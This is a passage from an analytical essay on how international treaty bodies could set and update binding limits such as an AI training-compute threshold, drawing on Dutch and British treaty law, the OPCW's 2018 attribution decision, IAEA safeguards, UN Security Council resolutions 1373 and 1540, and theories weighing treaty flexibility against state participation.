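In the Netherlands, a treaty body's decision can become law without further action by parliament. Under Articles 93 and 94 of the *Constitution of the Netherlands*, an international body's decision binds everyone once it is published, if its content is capable of doing so, and it overrides conflicting Dutch legislation. The main requirement is that the content be precise enough for a judge to apply.

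The Dutch Supreme Court set that hurdle fairly low in a 2014 case. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention obliges states to protect people from smoke in indoor public places. The Dutch government had exempted small cafés without staff from its smoking ban, and the court struck down the exemption. It reasoned that the convention could be applied even though it was addressed to states, because the required result was clear. In 2019 the court upheld a ruling against separate smoking rooms in cafés. That ruling rested partly on non-binding guidelines adopted by the convention's parties.

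A threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is far more precise than a duty to protect people from smoke, so a Dutch judge could probably use it to set aside a national exemption or permit. But punishing a company for exceeding it would almost certainly require a Dutch statute creating the offence.

British courts start from the opposite rule. The government makes treaties, but judges cannot apply them as law until Parliament has passed a statute. Parliament has little control over the treaties themselves. Under a 2010 act, the government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the House of Commons can delay ratification repeatedly. Because this procedure applies to ratification, a change that takes effect by tacit acceptance or majority vote usually escapes it. The act also excludes most decisions that a body takes under a treaty without amending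 it.

The need for a statute gives Parliament the final say on what companies must do, but Parliament can delegate that power too. Since 2015, British ministers have been able to write shipping regulations that refer to international rules as amended from time to time, so later changes by the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, can become British law without a new regulation. This is moving incorporation, as in the American Clean Air Act, but Britain has no nondelegation doctrine that might restrict it. The result resembles Dutch law, except that Parliament can repeal the arrangement by simple majority.

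### What a movable limit would need

A treaty whose limit bound only states would be the easiest to accept. The Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom could join by simple majority, and Denmark probably could too. Poland is harder to predict, because Article 90 of its constitution does not expressly exempt bodies whose decisions bind only the state, and a careful government would seek a two-thirds majority.

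If the limit applied directly to companies, the approval threshold would rise to 127 parliamentary votes in Norway and to 150 votes or a referendum in Denmark. Poland would need a two-thirds majority or a referendum. The Netherlands would still need only a simple majority unless the treaty conflicted with its constitution. Few governments would seek this higher level of approval when a standing statute, like the German ones on shipping conventions, can let a ministry put each new limit into force.

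The treaty's drafting matters as much as the majority needed to approve it. The treaty should specify which quantity can be changed, within what range and for what purpose, which would satisfy the Danish test and help with the German and Polish ones. It should give every party a seat, because Norway could not otherwise use Article 115 of its constitution. It should also let each state choose which authority implements a new limit and who may instruct that authority. Requiring independent national regulators might make enforcement faster and more honest, but in Norway it would turn an ordinary obligation into a transfer of power, and 43 of the Storting's 169 members could then block it if the transfer was more than minor.

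## Do international bodies outgrow their mandates?

Precise limits on a treaty body's powers protect states only if the body keeps to them. Critics fear that a body with power over one number will use that power, or the expertise it builds up, to act on matters the states never handed over. For example, a council allowed to adjust a compute threshold for training AI models might start counting the computation used to run finished models, then ask to inspect data centres, and finally announce which governments are in breach. Each step could look like a reasonable way to make the threshold work.

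Mandate expansion means growth beyond what the states understood when they created the body. Such growth is not always ultra vires, or beyond the body's legal powers, and the states may all agree to it. The difficult cases arise when a majority thinks the treaty already allows a new task and a minority disagrees.

### Agents and bureaucracies

In *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), Darren Hawkins, David Lake, Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney treat states as principals and an international body as their agent. The agent has its own interests, such as a bigger budget, and knows things the states don't. Hawkins and his colleagues use "slack" to mean independent action that the states don't want, whether the agent does too little or pursues its own policy. States can reduce slack by writing narrower rules, monitoring the body, choosing its staff, setting up a second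 body to check it, or cutting its budget. But these controls take money and effort, and narrower rules remove some of the flexibility that made delegation attractive.

Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore put more weight on how international officials think. In *Rules for the World* (2004), they argue that these officials have authority because people see them as impartial experts, and that this lets them define what counts as a problem and who should solve it. When the International Monetary Fund's programmes for countries with payments problems failed, in their account, its economists concluded that they needed to influence more of the domestic economy. Failure therefore gave the Fund a larger role without anyone having to seek power. If this account is right, monitoring and budget control may not be enough to prevent such growth, because governments may come to see the problem as the experts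 do.

How often international bodies outgrow their mandates depends on the kind of organisation. Liesbet Hooghe, Tobias Lenz and Gary Marks followed 76 international organisations from 1950 to 2010 for *A Theory of International Organization* (2019). Those founded for broad cooperation tended to move into new policy fields, while those founded for a specific task mostly kept to it. This is reassuring about a body that only sets a threshold, although counting policy fields misses bodies that gain new powers within their original field, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons did in 2018.

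### The vote on naming attackers

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention through a Conference of all the parties, an Executive Council of 41 of them, and a Technical Secretariat of inspectors and other staff. Its fact-finding mission in Syria could report that chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. A joint team that the UN Security Council created in 2015 did name attackers, and held the Syrian government responsible for several attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed an extension, and the team's mandate ended in November 2017. The OPCW's director-general called the lack of attribution a "major gap", according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*.

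At the end of May 2018, eleven states asked for a special session of the OPCW's Conference. Four weeks later, the Conference adopted a British proposal telling the Secretariat to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. *Chemical weapons*, by McLeish, records a vote of 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions. The Convention requires a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, which excludes abstentions. If all 26 abstainers had voted no, the proposal would have fallen six votes short. The decision also extended the new task beyond Syria by letting the OPCW help any state that asked to identify attackers on its own territory.

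In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018), delivered before the vote, the head of the Russian delegation argued that states had joined a technical organisation and had never agreed to let it assign blame. He said that giving it that function required a formal amendment, which a single negative vote can defeat. He added that where UN members were concerned, only the Security Council and international courts could identify perpetrators. China (2022) later accepted that the vote had followed the rules of procedure, but maintained that this could not make valid a decision that went beyond the Convention.

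India's objection is harder to attribute to loyalty to Syria. *Explanation of Vote by India on the Draft Decision by UK* (Indian Embassy in the Netherlands, 2018) supports holding attackers accountable but calls the decision "tantamount to an amendment". India thought the decision gave the director-general "unprecedented and unchecked powers" and made the investigator a judge as well.

The supporters' legal answer is in the decision itself, OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018). It cites articles that let the Conference decide any matter within the scope of the Convention and act to promote the Convention's purpose. It also cites a paragraph that requires inspectors investigating alleged use to report any information they find that might identify where the weapons came from. The decision uses similar wording when it directs the Secretariat to report information "potentially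 relevant to the origin of those chemical weapons". Supporters could therefore argue that the Secretariat would only be doing more of what it already had to do.

Orakhelashvili (2020), in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*, concludes that the decision exceeded the Conference's powers. He argues that the OPCW's role is to verify whether states possess banned weapons, whereas attribution concerns how a state behaved in a conflict. He also thinks the Convention gives the Secretariat only a supporting role, which the Conference cannot enlarge. But he rejects Russia's claim that attribution belongs to the Security Council alone, because finding someone responsible is not the same as using coercion.

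The text of the Convention favours the supporters. It provides for investigations of use as well as possession, and a clause that Orakhelashvili himself quotes has the Secretariat carry out functions the Conference delegates to it. But few governments that ratified in the 1990s can have expected the OPCW to name an air force as the attacker, which goes further than passing on clues about a weapon's origin. The decision was probably lawful, but it still expanded the mandate.

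### What the opponents could do about it

The Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019. It cannot assign criminal guilt or make a final finding that a state broke the Convention, but its reports have had consequences. In April 2020 it found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons three times in March 2017. A year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to the Oman Observer.

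Opponents tried several of the controls that Hawkins and his colleagues describe. China and Russia proposed a working group to review how the OPCW would carry out the decision, but lost by 82 votes to 30. Russia and Iran tried to amend the 2019 budget, which included money for attribution, but the Conference passed the budget by 99 votes to 27. These controls can protect states from a secretariat that acts alone, but they do little to protect a minority of states when the majority wants the expansion.

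By mid-2025, the team was part of a new Office of Special Missions (OPCW, 2025). In October 2025, Russia repeated its position that attribution goes beyond the Convention (TASS, *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons*, 2025). In March 2026, China's ambassador objected to making the mechanism permanent (Shen, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation*, 2026). Both countries remain parties to the Convention.

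Syria changed its position after its government fell in December 2024. The new authorities recognised the team's mandate in February 2025, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. They also gave investigators full access for the first time, according to the team's fifth report (OPCW, 2026), which covers a 2016 chlorine attack that injured 35 named people. *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) reports that Syria got its voting rights back in July 2026. Syria's cooperation made the team more useful, but a later government's approval does not settle whether the Conference had the power to create the team in 2018.

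### Nuclear inspections after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faced a similar gap in 1991, when its inspectors discovered after the Gulf War that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Some of the work was done at a site the agency regularly inspected. Inspectors had mostly checked the material that governments declared, and Iraq had not declared the programme.

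The International Atomic Energy Agency and its Board of Governors, on which 35 states now sit, sorted possible ways to strengthen inspections by whether existing agreements already allowed them. Those agreements covered all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, so the Board reasoned that inspectors could check whether a declaration was complete as well as correct. In 1992 it reaffirmed the agency's right to request special inspections of undeclared sites and asked states to report plans for new plants earlier. From 1995 inspectors could also take swabs at places they already had a right to visit, to look for traces of undeclared work.

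The agency concluded, however, that it needed new legal authority for routine access to places with no nuclear material, such as workshops that make centrifuge parts. In May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which binds only states that choose to conclude one. More than 140 have done so.

Relying on existing agreements led to disputes over what states had already accepted. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993 and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2007 Iran returned to the older rule on reporting new plants, although the International Atomic Energy Agency insisted that it could not do so unilaterally. Asking for fresh consent avoided these disputes but left gaps where inspection mattered most. Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003, never brought it fully into force and stopped applying it in 2021.

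The IAEA's approach shows that an organisation can gain major powers without imposing them on members that object. This was easier for the IAEA because it already inspected countries under separate agreements. A common limit on AI training would be less useful if each state could decide whether a new power applied to it.

### Adding Novichok agents to the list

The OPCW's members showed more restraint over the Convention's lists of controlled chemicals. In March 2018 someone poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the lists. Britain blamed Russia. That October, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of such agents, and in late November Russia submitted five proposals of its own.

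Under the Convention's simplified procedure for technical changes, the director-general evaluates a proposal, and the Executive Council recommends accepting or rejecting it. The recommendation stands unless a party objects within ninety days. If a party objects, the Conference decides whether the change qualifies as technical and whether to adopt it, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. The majority therefore decides how far its own power to make changes extends.

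The Council backed the three countries' proposal in January 2019, but an objection sent the matter to the Conference. Russia (2019) complained that agreement was difficult "even on such a technical issue". In November the Conference nevertheless adopted two decisions by consensus, one based on each side's proposals. These were the first changes to the lists, according to *Strengthening global regimes* (2020), a study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The new controls took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the British ambassador, Wilson, in *94nd session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. That was almost twenty months after the first proposal.

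States that were still fighting over attribution could agree to this binding change partly because it was small and of a familiar kind. The Convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so listing the Novichoks added duties to declare them and accept inspections but did not widen the ban. Each side also got chemicals of its choice onto the list.

### Who can rule that a body went too far

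The International Court of Justice (ICJ) gave the clearest judicial refusal to let an international body exceed its mandate in 1996. By eleven votes to three, the judges declined to answer a question from the World Health Organization's (WHO) assembly about whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law. They reasoned that the WHO could deal with the effects of nuclear weapons on health, but that those effects were the same whether or not using the weapons was lawful. They also held, in a passage Orakhelashvili quotes, that following the voting rules does not validate a decision beyond a body's powers (ultra vires), an idea China relied on in 2022.

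In other opinions, the ICJ has interpreted the powers of international bodies more broadly. In 1949 the judges advised that the UN could claim compensation for the killing of its mediator in Jerusalem, although the UN Charter did not mention such claims. They held that the UN had implied powers to do what its duties required. In 1962 they treated the costs of peacekeeping in Egypt and the Congo as UN expenses, although the Charter did not mention peacekeeping either. They presumed that an action suited to one of the UN's stated purposes was within its powers. France and the Soviet Union still refused to pay, and the other members never enforced the penalty of stripping the two countries of their General Assembly votes.

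These opinions support different conclusions because almost any new task can look useful for a broad purpose. If a treaty's stated purpose is to prevent dangerous AI, a council could use the 1962 presumption to defend nearly any action, which is another reason to state the purpose narrowly.

An ICJ advisory opinion can correct an international body that is willing to follow it. In 1960 the court advised that the UN's shipping agency had wrongly left Liberia and Panama off its safety committee, and the agency replaced the committee. But advisory opinions are not binding, and the losing side often cannot request one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only the Conference or the Executive Council may request one, with the UN General Assembly's permission. Two states can also take a dispute to the ICJ, but only if both agree. Russia would therefore have needed help from the states that had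 outvoted it, and no international court has ruled on the 2018 decision.

The European Union is unusual in letting a member state ask the Court of Justice to annul an EU act. Most treaties have nothing similar, so the majority can act on its own reading of the treaty even if the minority calls the result void. Drafters could let any party obtain a binding ruling before a body takes on a new task. Great powers may dislike that because judges would make the final decision.

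### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

A closed list of what a body may change has the best record of keeping it within its mandate. Such a list kept the Montreal Protocol's parties from adding hydrofluorocarbons by adjustment. But a list can omit close substitutes. In August 2020, about ten weeks after the Novichok controls took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a similar agent that was not listed.

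A list of changeable items does not stop a majority from giving the body a new kind of task. The Chemical Weapons Convention had such lists in 2018, but they had no bearing on whether its body could determine who was responsible for chemical attacks. A treaty should therefore also list the body's functions and require fresh consent for any new one, as the IAEA did for its wider inspections. For an AI treaty, that would mean separating the power to change a threshold from the powers to redefine computation, inspect data centres or judge violations.

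Expiry dates can end a mandate, but other states may revive the task elsewhere. The joint team on Syria stopped work when the Security Council failed to renew it, and the OPCW's members took over attribution seven months later. An expiry date also gives power to whoever can block renewal, as Russia could alone in the Security Council. The 87 to 15 vote against Syria in 2021 suggests that the OPCW's attribution team would have survived if it had needed a two-thirds vote to continue.

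The evidence that periodic review keeps international bodies within their mandates is weak. The Convention's members hold a review conference about every five years, and the one that opened in November 2018 ended without an agreed report. A disputed power stays in place when a review can change it only by consensus.

Caps on how far a single decision may go have hardly any track record, because neither the Montreal Protocol nor the Chemical Weapons Convention has one. Such caps are sensible because they give governments time to react, but small steps add up. A body that could halve a threshold once a year could cut it to an eighth in three years, so the treaty would still need to set a minimum below which the threshold could not fall.

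The right to withdraw from a treaty protects a state more than it restrains the treaty body. Russia and China stayed in the Convention after losing the 2018 vote, and the possibility of their leaving did not sway the majority. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and inspectors lost access to the country that worried them most.

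## When the Security Council makes general rules

A treaty body can bind only states that have joined the treaty, and they can usually leave. The UN Security Council is the extreme case, because nine of its fifteen members can bind all 193 UN members without ratification or an opt-out. Most of its decisions concern a particular conflict or country. But in 2001 and 2004 it ordered every state to pass laws on a general subject, and lawyers still disagree about whether the UN Charter allows this.

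### The route through the Charter

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. The Council usually bases a binding decision on an Article 39 finding of a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 41 then lets the Council order measures short of armed force, such as cutting off trade or diplomatic relations. A decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Article 103 gives members' duties under the Charter priority over their duties under other treaties.

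The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Council decides what counts as one, and no court has the power to annul its decision. In 1995 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that the Council could create a court under Article 41, even though the article does not mention courts, because the measures listed there are only examples. The judges also observed that no UN body has formal power to enact laws directly binding on states, so both sides of the later debate can cite the ruling.

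### From one conflict to every state

The Council had already stretched its powers in the 1990s, when it set up tribunals, administered territories and drew a border between Iraq and Kuwait. But Marschik (2005) points out in *The Security Council as World Legislator?* that until 2001 the Council always did so to restore peace in a particular place. When it imposed trade sanctions on Iraq, for example, it named the offender and set conditions for lifting them.

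The Council adopted resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. *Security Council Resolution 1373* (2001) describes "any act of international terrorism" as a threat to peace and requires every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. Several of these duties came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified and that was not yet in force. The Council made them binding on all 189 UN members at the time, with no end date and no definition of terrorism.

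The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) did something similar for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It treats their spread in general as the threat to peace, without naming a country or an incident. States must not help non-state actors get these weapons. They must also secure dangerous materials, control exports, and adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use the weapons.

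This generality makes the two resolutions look like legislation. Talmon (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislature*, reports that the Council's president described the planned 2004 resolution as a major step towards having the Council "legislate for the rest of the United Nations' membership".

### Winning over the objectors in 2004

President George W. Bush proposed the resolution in a speech to the General Assembly in September 2003. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*, a fact sheet from a disarmament group, the five permanent members then negotiated for months before showing a draft to the ten elected members. During these talks, China objected to a reference to interdiction, which might have supported stopping ships at sea, and the others agreed to drop it.

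More than a third of all UN members spoke in the Council's open debate on 22 April 2004. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, had particular reason to worry because the scientist who had led its nuclear weapons programme had just confessed to selling technology abroad. Its ambassador, Munir Akram, argued that the threat was not imminent and that existing treaties already specified what laws states should pass. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, quoted him as saying that a Council in which five nuclear powers hold vetoes was not the right body to oversee non-proliferation.

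India, which had no seat on the Council, said it would not accept obligations from treaties it had never joined. Indonesia argued that states can take on legal obligations only voluntarily. Nepal warned the Council against acting as a world legislature, administration and court at once. Algeria said the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate, but accepted that it had to act in this exceptional case.

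The sponsors revised the draft three times. The final text provides that nothing in it alters the rights and duties of the parties to the main weapons treaties. This helped states already in those treaties more than it helped India. The preamble also recalls the duty to fulfil disarmament obligations, a concern of many countries that resented the nuclear powers' arsenals. British diplomats said any enforcement action would need a new Council decision.

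The Council adopted the resolution on 28 April by fifteen votes to none, but not every member that voted for it accepted that the Council had the power to make general rules. In its explanation of vote, *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Pakistan's mission to the UN said the sponsors had assured it that the resolution filled a gap in international law and left the content of legislation to each state. The mission also repeated that the Council "cannot legislate for the world".

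The Council adopted the resolution seven months after Bush's speech, far less time than a worldwide treaty normally takes. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), a briefing by the British think tank Chatham House, counted this speed among the resolution's advantages. The Council set up a committee to monitor the resolution for no more than two years, but has repeatedly extended its mandate, most recently until November 2032.

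### Does the Charter allow legislation?

Szasz (2002), in *The Security Council Starts Legislating*, welcomed resolution 1373 as a new tool. He thought that ordinary treaty-making had fallen behind urgent problems and that the Council could help if it used the power prudently.

Talmon also accepts the power but argues that the Council may legislate only to deal with a threat to peace, and that its rules must be necessary and proportionate and should reflect the general will of the UN's members. These limits would rule out using Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that contains Articles 39 and 41, as a general substitute for treaties. But nobody outside the Council can enforce them, and a permanent member's veto protects only that member's interests.

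Critics hold that Chapter VII gives the Council the powers of a police force. On this view, as Musmeci (2023) describes it, the Council must confine itself to specific situations. In 2003, Matthew Happold applied this argument to resolution 1373 and concluded that the Council had exceeded its powers. José Alvarez objected the same year that such resolutions bypass the multilateral treaty, the usual way states make law together.

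The critics have good evidence in the Charter's history and text. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, the Philippines proposed letting the General Assembly make binding international law with the Council's approval, and the conference rejected the idea by 26 votes to 1. Delegations that refused this power to the Assembly, where every state has a vote, probably did not mean to give it to the Council. Under Article 26, the Council is to draw up plans for regulating armaments and submit them to the members, which suggests that states were meant to make the final decision on arms limits.

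But the wording of Articles 39 and 41 favours the defenders. Article 39 covers "any threat to the peace", and neither article says that the threat must come from a named state or that the response must be temporary. Governments have also become used to the practice. In 2014 more than a hundred countries co-sponsored the Council resolution that required all states to make it a crime to travel abroad for terrorism. Several governments had called this kind of rule illegitimate ten years earlier. This makes it hard to argue today that the Council can never legislate, although support for rules against terrorism is poor evidence that governments would accept Council legislation on something else.

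### Did states consent by joining?

Anyone who defends the power on grounds of consent has to rely on Article 25, which is open-ended in the same way as the International Monetary Fund's charter. In 1945 a government could foresee being ordered to stop trading with an aggressor, but it could hardly have foreseen being ordered to rewrite its banking law. Only the four states that joined after September 2001 (Switzerland, East Timor, Montenegro and South Sudan) could see from practice that the Council might legislate. Staying in the UN is also weak evidence of consent, since the Charter has no withdrawal clause and membership is close to indispensable. Indonesia, the only state to have announced its withdrawal, did so in 1965 and returned the next year.

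Consent therefore supports the Council's power to act in an emergency much better than its power to write permanent rules. The 2004 procedure helped a little, because states without a vote could speak before the text was final. Hou (2023) argues for the legitimacy of legislative resolutions. Even so, 176 of the UN's 191 members at the time had no vote on resolution 1540, and the Council's ten elected members could block it only if at least seven of them withheld their support.

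### What states did about resolution 1540

By August 2025, 185 states had sent the Council at least one report on how they were carrying out the resolution, and eight had sent none. The 1540 Committee, which monitors the resolution, had received 539 reports, an average of about three per reporting state over 21 years. Only two states had added information in the latest reporting period.

These figures show how many states reported, not how many complied. The resolution "decides" that states must pass and enforce laws, but only "calls upon" them to report, so the 185 states that reported were formally answering a request. Their reports may describe laws that a government passed earlier, hopes to pass or does not enforce.

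The United Nations reported in 2025 that only 48 states had submitted national plans for carrying out the resolution. It also recorded 33 requests for help from 24 states. Those requests suggest that some governments fall short because they lack customs officers, laboratories or people who can draft export laws, rather than because they reject the Council's authority.

The resolution did prompt some governments to consider their export controls for the first time, according to an early assessment by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group. The institute also found that the way the permanent members had negotiated the text made some states, even ones that agreed with its aims, suspicious of how those members might enforce it. It is unclear how much new law the resolution led to, because the Chemical Weapons Convention already required its parties to ban chemical weapons in private hands,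 and the biological weapons treaty contained a similar duty.

Resolution 1373 imposed the main duties in the 1999 treaty on terrorist financing and called on states to join the treaty. Nearly all of them have since done so, and most governments gave their formal consent only after the Council had imposed those duties.

Compliance now depends partly on the Council's administrative work. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2026) records that the United States had to deliver the committee's annual briefing in March 2026 because the Council had not yet appointed that year's committee chairs. The committee had, however, published its first technical guide to national export controls and was preparing a comprehensive review for 2027.

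The record is evidence against the prediction that states will ignore a rule they never approved, but it is weaker evidence that they will obey a burdensome one. Few governments want terrorists to have nerve gas, and resolution 1540 lets each state choose the laws it considers appropriate. A compute limit would allow much less choice, and some governments would want to exceed it.

### Could the Council set limits on AI?

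The Security Council probably has the legal power to require every state to prohibit some kind of AI development, but it would first have to find that the development threatened the peace. It has never made such a finding. *Aware but Unwired* (2026), a report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the question of how AI fits under Article 39 as underdeveloped. It also says the permanent members lack the consensus needed even to create a new body or agenda item for AI.

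The Council has discussed AI more and more. It held a high-level debate in September 2025. Before the debate, Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* noted that members disagreed about whether the Council should deal with AI threats at all. That December, four of the fifteen members (Denmark, France, Greece and Slovenia) issued a joint statement on AI and security, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

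On 23 September 2026, France convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI spreads knowledge useful for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, which would bring it within the Council's remit. Liberia's ambassador agreed that technology affecting war and sovereignty was "squarely within the purview of the Council", as The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports.

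The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Russia's deputy ambassador said that states should decide on controls nationally and that international dialogue must rest on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as open to oversight within the UN. But either the United States or Russia could veto a resolution.

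No Council member appears to have proposed a binding limit on AI development, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres did not ask for one when he addressed the Council on 24 November. He called for common baselines for advanced systems and a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

A narrow rule on misuse is much more plausible. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, asked the Council in September to start with agreements such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). Resolution 1540 already covers part of this by requiring states to forbid non-state actors from making such weapons by any means or helping others do so. A new resolution could also require states to make developers test their models for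 this kind of danger. Like the earlier two resolutions, it would mainly restrict private groups that all five permanent members fear.

A cap on training compute would instead fall most heavily on the United States and China, which can each veto it. They would have to agree on the cap first, and the Council could then extend it to everyone else. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent. The permanent members negotiated it together with Germany and the EU, and the Council endorsed it six days after it was concluded. Under domestic law, the cap might still not bind American companies. A 1945 statute lets the president carry out Article 41 measures by restricting dealings with foreign countries, but a limit on training inside the United States would probably need a new act of Congress.

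Updating the cap could be harder than adopting it. If the Council wrote a number into a resolution without an expiry date, one permanent member could veto any later attempt to change or repeal it. The Council could leave updates to a committee, as it did when it let its North Korea sanctions committee add to a list of banned goods. But that committee decides by consensus, so any of its fifteen members can block a change, including the ten that have no veto in the Council.

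## Does easier change drive states away?

Governments can refuse to join a new treaty, even though they cannot realistically leave the UN. Opponents of changing limits by majority vote expect many to refuse, because a state that others can outvote has less reason to sign. Supporters expect the opposite, because a treaty is worth more to its members if its limits can be updated as circumstances change. Both effects are plausible, so the answer depends on which is larger.

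### Flexibility against control

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, assume that states design institutions deliberately to get what they want, so institutions differ because the problems behind them differ. The theory compares institutions on five features: membership, the scope of issues, centralisation, control over decisions and flexibility. It explains these features by four kinds of problem: disputes over who gains most from a deal, the temptation to cheat, large numbers of states with unequal power, and uncertainty. The most relevant kind of uncertainty here is about "the state of the world", meaning that states do not know what their actions or agreements will lead to.

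The theory consists of sixteen conjectures, which its authors offer as generalisations and not as proofs. Six bear on changing a limit.

| What increases | What states should choose | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the state of the world | More flexibility | A fixed deal may turn out badly |
| Uncertainty about the state of the world | More control for each state, such as a veto | Risk-averse states want protection from surprises |
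| Conflict over who gains | More flexibility | States bargain less hard over terms they can revisit |
| Number of states | Less flexibility | Renegotiation gets slower and costlier |
| Number of states | Less control for each state | Many vetoes lead to paralysis |
| Inequality among contributors | Unequal control | Important contributors demand more say |

According to the two conjectures, uncertainty makes a state want both limits that can be changed and a veto over each change. The two conflict under majority voting, which makes limits easier to change by removing the veto.

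States may accept changes made without each one's consent when a treaty has many parties. Renegotiation then becomes so slow that, as Koremenos and colleagues suggest, states may prefer a "quasi-legislative institution" with power to adjust the terms. Each state gives up its veto because it benefits when no other state has one, and its right to withdraw limits what it can lose. Delaying the easier procedure can also help. For the first thirty years of the Antarctic Treaty, states could change it only by unanimous agreement. Since then, any party has been able to call a conference that decides by majority, although the changes still need ratification.

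So the theory does not predict whether easier change attracts or repels states. It is also hard to refute, because an observer can usually find a conjecture that fits whatever design states chose. It is more useful as a list of things to look at.

### Depth against participation

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Governments readily join and obey shallow treaties, so near-universal membership may only mean that a treaty requires little. In 1998 the three argued that a group of committed states that admits others later will end up with deeper cooperation than a group that starts with everyone, because reluctant founders would keep the rules weak.

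Gilligan (2004) replied that this trade-off depends on every member having to adopt the same policy. If a treaty can set stricter obligations for some members than for others, a reluctant state can join without weakening what the rest do. The Montreal Protocol did this by giving developing countries later deadlines. Gilligan also doubted that founders had been as selective as the argument implies. GATT, the postwar trade agreement, admitted India in 1948, when India was one of the most protectionist countries. The International Monetary Fund opened with 39 members because its designers wanted as many as possible.

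A state deciding whether to join a treaty will consider how deep the treaty is likely to become, as well as how deep it is at signature, because its lawyers will read the amendment clause. Starting with a shallow treaty to attract many states and then deepening it by vote may therefore not avoid the trade-off.

### An illustration with numbers

As an illustration, suppose a fixed treaty is worth 6 to a state, an adjustable one is worth 10 because its limits keep up with technology, and staying outside is worth 0. Under majority rule, the state has a probability *p* of losing a vote, which reduces the treaty's value to it by *L*. The adjustable treaty is then worth 10 − *pL*, and the state prefers it to the fixed one only if *pL* is below 4.

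If the state has a one-in-five chance of losing and a loss would reduce its benefit by 10, then *pL* is 2 and the adjustable treaty is worth 8. If a loss would reduce its benefit by 30, *pL* is 6 and the treaty is worth only 4. This state would argue for a fixed treaty in the negotiations, but if the others insisted on an adjustable one, it would still join, because 4 is better than nothing. It would stay out only if *pL* exceeded 10. The strength of a government's objections to majority change during negotiations is therefore a poor guide to whether it will join.

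A state's decision also depends on what it would gain or lose by staying out. If it would enjoy benefits worth 3 without accepting any limits, it stays out once *pL* exceeds 7. If it would instead lose 5 because members refuse to trade with outsiders, it stays out only once *pL* exceeds 15.

Multiplying the probability of a loss (*p*) by its size (*L*) treats a 10 percent chance of losing 40 the same as a 40 percent chance of losing 10. Koremenos and colleagues assume that states are risk-averse, which would make them fear the rare large loss more. A treaty that restricts how far a limit can move may therefore reassure such states more than one that makes losing a vote less likely.

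An opt-out or a veto removes most of *L*, and either makes the adjustable treaty attractive to almost any state considered alone. But the other members have the same right. Suppose one of ten equal members wants a tighter limit, and each of the other nine has a one-in-ten chance of objecting. If everyone has a veto, the change passes only when none of the nine objects, which happens 39 percent of the time, so the extra value of 4 shrinks to about 1.5.

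As Helfer noted, the effect of opt-outs depends on how much damage one holdout can do. If the harm from each holdout adds up, each one removes about a tenth of the gain. But if a single holdout can undo everyone else's work, an opt-out leaves the other states no better off than a veto would.

| Rule for changing the limit | Value if harm adds up | Value if one objector can undo the gain |
|---|---|---|
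| No change possible | 6 | 6 |
| Every member has a veto | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Every member has an opt-out | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Majority binds all | 10, minus *pL* | 10, minus *pL* |

With fifty members instead of ten, the treaty with vetoes is worth 6.02, so it is hardly better than a fixed one.

### What the treaty data show

The obvious test is to compare the membership of similar treaties that do and don't let a majority of states change binding limits. Nobody seems to have done this, partly because so few treaties allow such changes. Existing studies test related claims.

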